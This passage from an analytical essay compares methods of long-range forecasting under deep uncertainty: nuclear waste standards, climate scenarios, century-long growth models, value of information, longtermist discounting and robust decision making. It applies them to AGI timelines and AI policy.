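Congress had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences to advise on safety standards for a second repository, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) found no scientific basis for projecting "the social, institutional, or technological status of future societies" over the long term. It concluded that nobody could make a supportable prediction of the chance of human intrusion over 10,000 years. Nobody knows which minerals will be valuable, how people will search for them, or whether they would notice and repair any damage to the repository.

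The committee knew about the WIPP exercise. Detlof von Winterfeldt, one of the exercise's three authors, reviewed the research on human intrusion for the committee as a consultant, according to the National Research Council. The committee thought scientists could put usable limits on the effects of groundwater, earthquakes, volcanoes and climate at Yucca Mountain for about a million years, and it considered only people unpredictable.

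The committee proposed a test in place of a probability. In the test, someone drills one borehole from the surface, through a canister of waste and into the aquifer below, without realising the danger. The calculated risk to the people most exposed must be no higher than the limit for an undisturbed site. The committee suggested a yearly risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million as a starting point for that limit. The calculation also requires assumptions about where those people live and what they eat and drink. The committee wanted the EPA to set these through public rulemaking, using present-day knowledge and "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions, so that a licence applicant would not have to defend a theory of future society.

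This is more honest than giving a figure with no basis, but someone still has to use judgement to choose one borehole rather than ten. The test also can't help an official decide whether to spend the next million dollars on guards or stronger canisters, because that depends on how likely intrusion is.

It proved harder to settle the project's present politics than to make assumptions about future politics. In 2004 a federal court struck down the EPA's 10,000-year compliance period as inconsistent with the academy's advice. The EPA (2008) issued a revised standard that covered a million years. Less than two years later the Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application, and Congress soon stopped funding the project.

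### Forty scenarios and no odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100, based on six computer models and different assumptions about population, technology and cooperation between countries. It assigned no probabilities and said that no scenario was the most likely. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100 but did not say which part of the range was more likely.

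The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that May. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that policymakers first needed to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that if experts would not estimate this, readers who knew less would make their own estimates.

The obvious way to assign probabilities to scenarios is to treat them all as equally likely, and by July climate modellers had done so with the 35 scenarios that were complete enough to use. They got a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9 °C. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because the result depends on how many scenarios of each kind people happened to write. Suppose 7 of the 35 scenarios lead to dangerous warming, which gives a 20% chance. If one research group then adds five variants of a high-emissions future, all leading to dangerous warming, the chance rises to 12/40, or 30%, even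 though nothing has happened to make high emissions more likely.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in July that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely (Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*). They argued that probabilities suit natural systems better than social ones, because people respond to forecasts.

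That is a good reason for caution, but as Grunberg and Modigliani showed, a forecast can sometimes account for its own effect. The IPCC's scenarios also deliberately left out new climate policies. A probability for one of these scenarios would have been conditional on no such policies, so no reaction by governments could have made it wrong. But such a conditional probability is not a forecast of how warm the world will be.

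Modellers followed Grübler and Nakicenovic's approach in the next sets of scenarios. Around 2011 they adopted four pathways defined by how much extra heat the atmosphere would trap in 2100, without specifying what sort of society would cause it. The five "shared socioeconomic pathways" that followed do describe institutions. In one, countries cooperate on sustainable development, while in another nationalism revives and countries become rivals. Modellers combine each pathway with stronger or weaker climate policy, so readers can see the effect of the policy separately from that of the society. Grubler, O'Neill and Van Vuuren (2006), in *Avoiding hazards of best-guess climate scenarios*, had continued to oppose singling out one scenario as the best guess.

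Many studies still singled out the highest of the four pathways as "business as usual", and in 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this pathway had become increasingly implausible. This supports Schneider's prediction that people would judge the likelihoods themselves. More recently, *The problems with climate scenarios, and how to fix them* again argues that policymakers and investors need to know both what can happen and how likely it is, and that current scenarios cover only the first.

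Other researchers did publish probabilities, with mixed results. In 2009 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that without new climate policy the world would most likely warm by about 5.2 °C by 2100, with a 90% range of 3.5 to 7.4 °C. Six years earlier the group's central estimate had been 2.4 °C, below the entire later range. In 2021 Kevin Rennert and colleagues at the research institute Resources for the Future instead asked experts to forecast emissions and to include their own views of how climate policy would change. The answers are therefore forecasts of what will happen, including political changes, and people will be able to check the early decades against actual emissions.

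### A century of economic growth

Estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide also need a forecast of how rich people will be. The US government's first official estimate gave equal weight to five growth scenarios that experts had chosen by judgement. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) replaced such scenarios with a statistical model that produces a probability distribution for income per person in 113 countries over the next hundred years.

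An earlier version of the paper, *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (2019), first fits a smooth curve to each country's data that keeps only movements lasting longer than about fifteen years, because booms and slumps that last a few years reveal little about the next century. For the countries with the longest records, this reduces 118 annual figures, from 1900 to 2017, to 17 numbers each.

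The second step splits each country's income into two parts:

*y*ᵢₜ = *f*ₜ + *c*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the logarithm of income per person in country *i* in year *t*, *f*ₜ is a trend common to the whole world, and *c*ᵢₜ is the country's distance above or below that trend. The trend's growth rate can drift for decades. The distances shrink slowly, with a half-life of 78 to 502 years for most countries, and groups of similar countries tend to move together.

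Finally, the computer estimates more than 800 unknown quantities and simulates many possible paths for the century. The simulations include the uncertainty in those estimates. Forecasting the countries together gives narrower ranges than forecasting each one alone, but Müller and colleagues still describe the uncertainty after a hundred years as "very wide". Much of it comes from compounding. Growth of 1% a year multiplies income by 2.7 in a century, 2% by 7.2 and 3% by 19.

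The model does not represent governments, but its data include the economic effects of two world wars, the Depression, China's revolution and reforms, and Liberia's collapse. Institutions that wrecked or revived an economy for decades therefore widen the forecast's range, without anyone having to predict which institutions would arise. This works to the extent that the upheavals of the next century resemble those of the last.

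In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus compared a survey of growth experts with a statistical projection. Their central estimate was that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is bell-shaped, there is about a two-thirds chance that average income in 2100 will be between 2.4 and 17 times its 2010 level. This spread was much wider than in existing forecasts.

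They also calculated a more than 35% chance that greenhouse-gas concentrations would exceed those in the highest of the four climate pathways, the one Hausfather and Peters later called implausible. That figure can be far too high even if their growth forecast is right, because cheap solar power and climate policy have weakened the link between income and emissions. A wide range for one quantity, such as growth, doesn't account for changes in what determines another, such as emissions.

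### Can AI forecasters borrow these methods?

AI forecasters already commonly **fix institutions by rule**. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume undisrupted science, and the AI Futures Project now assumes that developers go as fast as they can. The EPA could justify its rule because it needed a yes-or-no decision on a licence, and because buried waste doesn't affect who governs New Mexico. Advanced AI might well change who governs, or how, so a forecast for 2080 that holds the institutions of 2026 constant could leave out part of what it is meant to predict.

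The borehole test adapts better to AI. An evaluator could assume that someone steals a model, or that its developer's new owners abandon their safety rules, and ask whether the harm would stay within a set limit. The Yucca Mountain committee could use well-understood physics to trace radioactive material from a broken canister to a drinking well, but nobody has an equally reliable way to calculate what a stolen model would do.

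**Splitting the future into scenarios** suits AI better because it doesn't need a long series of data. But AI forecasters should not copy the WIPP teams' trees without thought. In the Southwest team's tree, political control comes first and technology follows from it. With AI, technology could instead shape political control, which would change the total.

Suppose half of all futures bring fast progress in AI and half slow progress. Without a ban, the chance of AGI by 2060 is 95% in the fast futures and 45% in the slow ones, and a ban lowers it to 20% in either. If a ban has a 20% chance regardless of progress, the overall chance of AGI is 60%. Now suppose that only fast progress alarms governments, so that a ban has a 40% chance in the fast futures and none in the slow ones. A ban is still 20% likely overall, but the chance of AGI drops to

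0.5 × (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20%) + 0.5 × 45% = 55%

because bans now occur only in the futures where AGI was most likely. A forecaster who asks one group of experts about politics and another about technology, and then multiplies their answers, would miss this.

**Widening the range from past data** is the hardest method to transfer. Müller and colleagues' rule would give about 11 numbers on long-run change for the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, and about three for a record of computing power that began in 2010. With so little data, the modeller's starting assumptions would mostly determine the width of the range. AGI is also an event rather than a quantity, so the extra uncertainty has to go into the hazard rate. That uncertainty lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 even if the average hazard stays the same, as in the example of one party governing for the whole century.

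The growth forecasts can be used more directly, because transformative AI would probably show up in income. Müller and colleagues' data all come from after the industrial revolution began, so their model is fitted to many disasters but no worldwide change of that kind. Read as a bell curve, Christensen and colleagues' estimate implies less than a 1% chance that growth will average more than 5% a year until 2100. That is hard to reconcile with the LEAP experts' average forecast of a 35% chance that AI will have an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, unless much of the effect does not appear in income statistics.

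A forecaster who takes both groups seriously can add a separate AI scenario to the economists' wide range. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of raising average growth above 5% until 2100, and otherwise the economists' distribution holds. The median rises only from 2.1% to about 2.6% a year, while the chance of growth above 5% rises from under 1% to about 25%. Almost all of that 25% comes from the AI forecast, which past growth data could not confirm.

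## When should a long-range AI forecast change a decision?

People who disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive can still agree on what to do about it. Other choices depend on a difference of a few percentage points in the forecast probability. Decision analysts tell these cases apart by calculating the value of information. A forecast is valuable to a decision-maker only if at least one of its possible results would change the choice.

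### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a government can spend 10 units on a measure that brings 100 units of benefit if transformative AI arrives by 2060 and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of arrival by then is *p*, the expected gain is 100*p* − 10, so the measure is worth funding whenever *p* is above 10%.

If one adviser says 30% and another says 90%, the government should pay in either case. If they say 5% and 15%, paying has an expected loss of 5 on the first estimate and an expected gain of 5 on the second, so the decision depends on which adviser is right. If the government trusts them equally, its own probability is 10% and it can expect to break even by paying. A study that revealed which adviser was right would let it pay only in the 15% case, for an average gain of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so it should be willing to spend up to 2.5 on the study. The same study would be worth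 nothing when the advisers say 30% and 90%, even though they are six times as far apart, because the government would pay either way.

Even a perfect forecast has a limited value, which is highest near the threshold:

| Probability by 2060 | Best choice now | Expected gain now | Expected gain with a perfect forecast | Value of the perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Don't pay | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
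| 10% | Either | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 30% | Pay | 20 | 27 | 7 |
| 90% | Pay | 80 | 81 | 1 |

LEAP's experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will affect society at least as much as agriculture did. A government that distrusted the panel and cut that figure to a third, about 12%, would still be above the 10% threshold and should still pay for the measure. But the threshold rises if the benefit is delayed. If the benefit of 100 comes only in 2060 and the government discounts the future at 3% a year, the benefit is worth about 37 today, and the measure is worth its cost only above 27%. The decision then depends heavily on how reliable the panel is, because 35% is above the new threshold and 12% is below it.

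### Dates, arrival and actors

Most practical choices depend on timing. The builders of a power plant need to know how much electricity AI will use during the plant's life, so a forecast without dates doesn't help them.

Some decisions depend mainly on whether AGI ever arrives. For example, an archive of professional work from 2025 would help evaluators test for AGI in 2040 or in 2140, if it were maintained.

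Other choices depend on who the actors will be. Suppose a government can either negotiate strict safety terms with the company now in the lead or license anyone who trains a very large model. The terms are worth 100 if that company builds the first AGI and nothing otherwise, while the licences are worth 60 whoever builds it. The terms are then the better choice only if the company has more than a 60% chance of building it first. At the death rate that Daepp and colleagues found for listed companies, the company has about a 71% chance of lasting five years and a 6% chance of lasting forty. Even if it kept its lead for as long as it existed, the terms would be better only if AGI arrived within about seven years. Unlike the decision about the archive, this choice therefore depends on whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2040.

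### Acting now or waiting

A government may also be able to postpone the choice and learn more. Suppose it considers two views of AI progress equally plausible. On the fast view, transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2060, and on the slow view it has a 2% chance. By 2036 the evidence will show which view is right. Paying 10 now has an expected gain of

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 − 10 = 6

If the government waits and pays only if the fast view proves right, the expected gain is 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10. That is 4 more than the expected gain from paying now, which would also be profitable on average.

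That calculation assumes AI won't arrive before 2036. If 10 of the fast view's 30 percentage points fall before then, waiting is worth only 5.5 and paying now is slightly better.

The advantage of waiting also disappears if the government can reverse its choice. If it could pay now and recover the full cost in 2036 after learning that progress was slow, paying now would also be worth 10, and the government would be protected in the meantime. So a decision-maker needs less confidence in a forecast to justify a reversible step. For example, a funder can end a research grant after three years, but a company can't take back a model's weights after releasing them for anyone to download.

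Institutional change also affects this calculation, because waiting works only if somebody in 2036 reads the evidence and acts on it. If there is a 60% chance that a later government will do so, the value of waiting falls from 10 to 6, the same as paying now.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

These sums are useful only if the probabilities mean something. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasts of existential risk (human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster) do not meet this condition. They accept that people may forecast such risks as an academic exercise, and that companies may find the forecasts helpful. But they object to governments relying on them, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably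 accept.

They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. The first is to point to similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have seen, but nobody has such a theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely between forecasters. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

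Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't settle whether a forecast should change a decision, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom reports them exactly while the other never goes below 1%. They calculate that identifying the better forecaster from their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and a trillion with a Brier score.

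Those figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck affects their scores more than the difference in their skill does. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and around 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score, or around a thousand if every event had a true chance below 1%. Organisers could run a test of that size, but it would measure skill at forecasting AI extinction only if the other rare events resembled it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the lack of similar events is therefore the stronger one.

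Critics replied within weeks. Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused the essay of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which can assign a probability without a set of similar events. This objection only partly applies, since Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular probabilities have too little support. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using such probabilities in policy. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argues that they complement scenario planning and let people keep track of who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects, so the disagreement is about whether skill at forecasting those milestones is any evidence of skill at forecasting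 extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unjustified and also predict that they would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how anyone can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also thought that a good policy should do well whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for making laws, but it doesn't make either restricting AI development or leaving it unrestricted safer.

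Suppose a restriction would cost the world $1 trillion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, the restriction is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.125%. Both tournament medians, 0.38% and 3%, are above that, so learning which is right would not change the decision. But if the restriction would raise the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no probability of extinction could justify it. The effect of restrictions therefore matters at least as much as the size of the risk, and a forecast of extinction alone contains no information about that effect.

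They propose instead that governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They have since said more about these policies. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies in their sense. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation, STABL, to develop this position. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they want to know how to speed up testing too. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, and that society's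 resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI is starting to automate AI research, and they want to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. This result is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, published the same day, that AI was already accelerating progress at one leading company, because AI can speed up researchers' programming and experiments long before it can choose a good research question.

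Investing in resilience is sensible even for a government that distrusts all probability estimates, because hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack are useful whoever launches it. But the government still has to decide how much to spend. A small programme is worth the money in almost any future, but a very large one is worth it only if serious attacks are likely enough, so the government needs a forecast to decide whether to fund it.

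### When later events undo the effect

A correct forecast can still be a poor reason to act if the effect of the action won't last until it matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines an extreme version of this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermists hold that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. Sceptics reply that nobody can predict such effects. Tarsney builds two models to assess how much this objection matters.

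In both models, someone acts today to raise the probability that the world will be in a better state a thousand years from now. Exogenous nullifying events, as Tarsney calls them, then arrive at a steady rate and wipe out the difference the action made. These events come in two forms. If the aim is to prevent human extinction, a later war might destroy the civilisation that the action saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to take its place.

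If these events arrive at a rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). If humanity never leaves Earth, the expected value of the action is

EV = *p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t* ≈ *p* × *v* / *r*

Here *p* is the increase in the probability of the better state, *v* is how much better that state is per year, and *T* is the 500 million years for which Earth may stay habitable. The short form on the right is accurate unless *r* is extremely small. In this approximation, the action adds a small chance of a benefit that lasts 1/*r* years on average.

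Tarsney compares $1 million spent on preventing extinction with $1 million spent on health programmes in poor countries, which he estimates would bring 10,000 years of healthy life. He counts those 10,000 years as one unit of value, which makes a living humanity worth about 600,000 units a year. To estimate *p*, the increase in the chance of survival from spending $1 million, he assumes that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise that chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. This gives *p* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he considers far too pessimistic. The expected value is then 0.000000012 / *r*, where *r* is the yearly rate of nullifying events, so preventing extinction is better only if such events come less than once in about 83 million years.

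In the second model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light:

EV = *p* × ∫₀ᵀ (*v* + *w* × *n*(*st*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

The new term multiplies *w*, the yearly value of each settled star, by *n*(*st*), the number of stars within the distance settlers travel by year *t* at speed *s*. *T* is now the time when the last stars burn out. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so lasting a little longer adds far more value. The threshold for *r* rises to 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years. The table gives the value of preventing extinction as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

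| Nullifying events | If humanity stays on Earth | If humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| One in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| One in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| One in a million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

The result is also sensitive to the other inputs. If *p* is one in ten billion and humanity produces a hundred times as much value each year, the Earth-only threshold rises to 0.006 events a year, or one in about 170 years.

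Nobody knows the rate *r*, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities. If someone assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement and another one-in-a-thousand chance to *r* being as low as one event in a million years, they should value preventing extinction at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. Almost all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both are true. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection if one is willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and that reasonable people may not be.

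### How institutional turnover enters the rate

Tarsney suggests that *r*, the yearly chance that an action stops making a difference, is probably higher for attempts to reform institutions than for attempts to prevent extinction, because later people can undo a reform or would have made it themselves. Suppose a new AI law is as fragile as an ordinary constitution, with a 3.3% chance of ending each year, and that a later government would otherwise have had a 5% chance each year of passing the same law. Adding the two chances gives an *r* of 8.3%, so passing the law now makes a difference for about 12 years on average. Counting only the chance of repeal would give 30 years.

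A law meant for the arrival of AGI is useful only if it still has an effect when AGI arrives. If AGI has a constant yearly chance *h* of arriving, and *r* is the yearly rate of events that would nullify the law, the chance that AGI arrives first is about *h* / (*h* + *r*). With *r* at 8.3%, that chance is 19% if *h* is 2% and 55% if *h* is 10%. AGI is certain to arrive eventually at either rate, but the law is worth nearly three times as much to someone who expects the higher one. Even a choice that seems to depend only on whether AGI ever arrives can therefore depend on when it arrives, because the law may not last until then.

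Uncertainty about institutional turnover strengthens the case for acting. If a reform is equally likely to have a 3.3% or a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it has about a 51% chance of surviving to 2100. If its annual chance of ending were known to be 1.7%, the average of the two, it would have only a 28% chance. Tarsney makes the same point about his models, where a long stretch without a nullifying event is evidence that such events are rare. But his models assume that the action doesn't affect the rate of these events. AGI might make that assumption false by destroying the institutions that reformers built, or by helping whoever is in power to make them permanent.

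### Ranges instead of a single number

Someone who can't defend one probability may be able to defend a range. In the first example, a range of 30% to 90% justifies paying, and a range of 1% to 8% justifies not paying.

A range of 5% to 15% includes the 10% threshold, so the decision-maker needs a further rule. One cautious rule is to judge each option by the probability in the range that is worst for that option. Suppose the measure costs 10 and brings a benefit of 100 if it is needed. The worst case for paying is a 5% chance of needing the measure, which gives an expected net loss of 5. Not paying always gives zero, so under this rule the decision-maker would not pay. Now suppose the measure instead prevents a loss of 100. The worst case for not paying is a 15% chance of that loss, which gives an expected loss of 15, while paying always costs 10. The decision-maker would now pay, although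 the costs and probabilities are the same. People who use ranges therefore have to decide how cautious to be and which outcomes to be cautious about.

Ranges can also correct a misleading average. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for an AI forecasting contest, Bates argued that averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude. If three equally credible advisers put a risk at 0.01%, 1% and 12%, the average is 4.3%, more than four times two of their estimates. That average is still the right figure for a single choice that has to be made today, but the spread shows that finding out which adviser is right could be very valuable.

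### Strategies that do tolerably well in many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe robust decision making, a method that begins without probabilities. It is for what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely the possibilities are, or which outcomes are best. They use it to decide what to do now rather than to predict the future.

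Analysts first list the actions available, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the standards different people would use to judge success, and how all these might be related. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one possible world with one strategy. People look at the results, propose a strategy, and have the computer search for futures in which it fails. They then revise the strategy and search again. They want a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

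In a trial on sustainable development, no fixed strategy passed this test, so Lempert and colleagues turned to strategies that change as evidence arrives. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost of the cuts.

A small invented example for AI shows the principle. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

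| Strategy | Transformative AI in the 2030s | Between 2040 and 2100 | Not this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Moderate preparation | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Crash programme | 20 | 25 | 40 |

*Regret* is the gap between a strategy's loss and the smallest possible loss in the same future. Waiting has a regret of 80 if AI arrives in the 2030s, and the crash programme has a regret of 40 if AI doesn't arrive this century. Moderate preparation never has a regret above 20, so a planner who wants to limit regret would choose it without having to decide which future is likely.

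### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

RAND, which published that study, took a similar approach to AGI in its 2026 review. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They rate the signals a planner might watch, placing the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates and trends in computing power and investment high in robustness. They rate specific dates and forecasts of economic impact low in robustness.

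These ratings don't measure accuracy, and the sources probably didn't shift towards earlier dates independently. The people behind the surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all seen the same AI systems improve.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the next few years make sense only if it is coming soon, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it is further off. For security, they recommend that governments respond to demonstrated AI capabilities and plan for the earlier plausible dates. Help for workers can wait until job losses are observed, but legislators need years to set up benefits and retraining, so they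 have to start before the losses appear.

They also consider the argument that governments should always plan for early arrival because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. They point out that this argument can justify almost any amount of precaution, and that badly designed rules do harm that is hard to see, such as preventing research. They still think better forecasting is worthwhile because it helps officials decide what to watch and when to reconsider. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the dates would change under a different investment policy, because a 20% probability alone doesn't show whether an action would raise or lower it.

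### Probabilities return

Critics object that planners who use scenario methods still rely on probabilities to choose which scenarios to plan for. Lempert and colleagues ask for "plausible" futures, and Sarma and colleagues ask for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Planners leave out an alien landing, for example, because they give it a negligible probability.

Adding a fourth future to the invented example changes the choice. In this future, transformative AI arrives before 2030, too soon for moderate preparation to help, and the losses are 100 for waiting, 95 for moderate preparation and 30 for the crash programme. Moderate preparation now has a regret of up to 65, while the crash programme's regret is still at most 40. A planner who wants to minimise the largest regret must therefore switch to the crash programme, whether the new future's probability is 50% or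 one in a million.

A planner who used probabilities would switch only if the fourth future was likely enough. Suppose the other three futures have chances of 20%, 40% and 40% if it doesn't happen. Moderate preparation then has an expected loss of 16 in those futures and the crash programme 30. Including the fourth future, the crash programme becomes the better choice when

16 × (1 − *q*) + 95 × *q* > 30

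where *q* is the probability of arrival before 2030. That is true when *q* is above about 18%.

The objection is right, but much of the method is still useful. Analysts can first find the futures in which a strategy fails, then ask how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different strategy. Lempert and colleagues do something close to this when they compare their preferred strategy with its best alternative in the futures where it performs worst. The planner in the example needs to judge only whether *q* is above 18%, which doesn't require a full forecast for the century. People who put *q* at 5% and at 12% can agree on moderate preparation. But *q* depends on how the other futures are weighted, so planners have to recalculate it for other weights.

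### Agreed triggers for review

A planner who chooses moderate preparation can also decide in advance what would justify revisiting that choice. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI systems completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require governments to rethink plans that assume AGI is decades away.

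There are reasons not to make a policy response automatic when AI crosses a set threshold. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and policy changed little each time. People also find it hard to define a threshold in advance and tend to dispute its meaning once AI has crossed it. Anyone who promises an automatic response can also withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

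A trigger that only requires a review is easier to keep, but somebody still has to notice when it is met. If the body that watches for it has a 3% chance of closing each year, it has about a 56% chance of still existing in 2045. Legislators can reduce that risk by giving a law an expiry date, so that their successors must reconsider the evidence even if nobody noticed the trigger.
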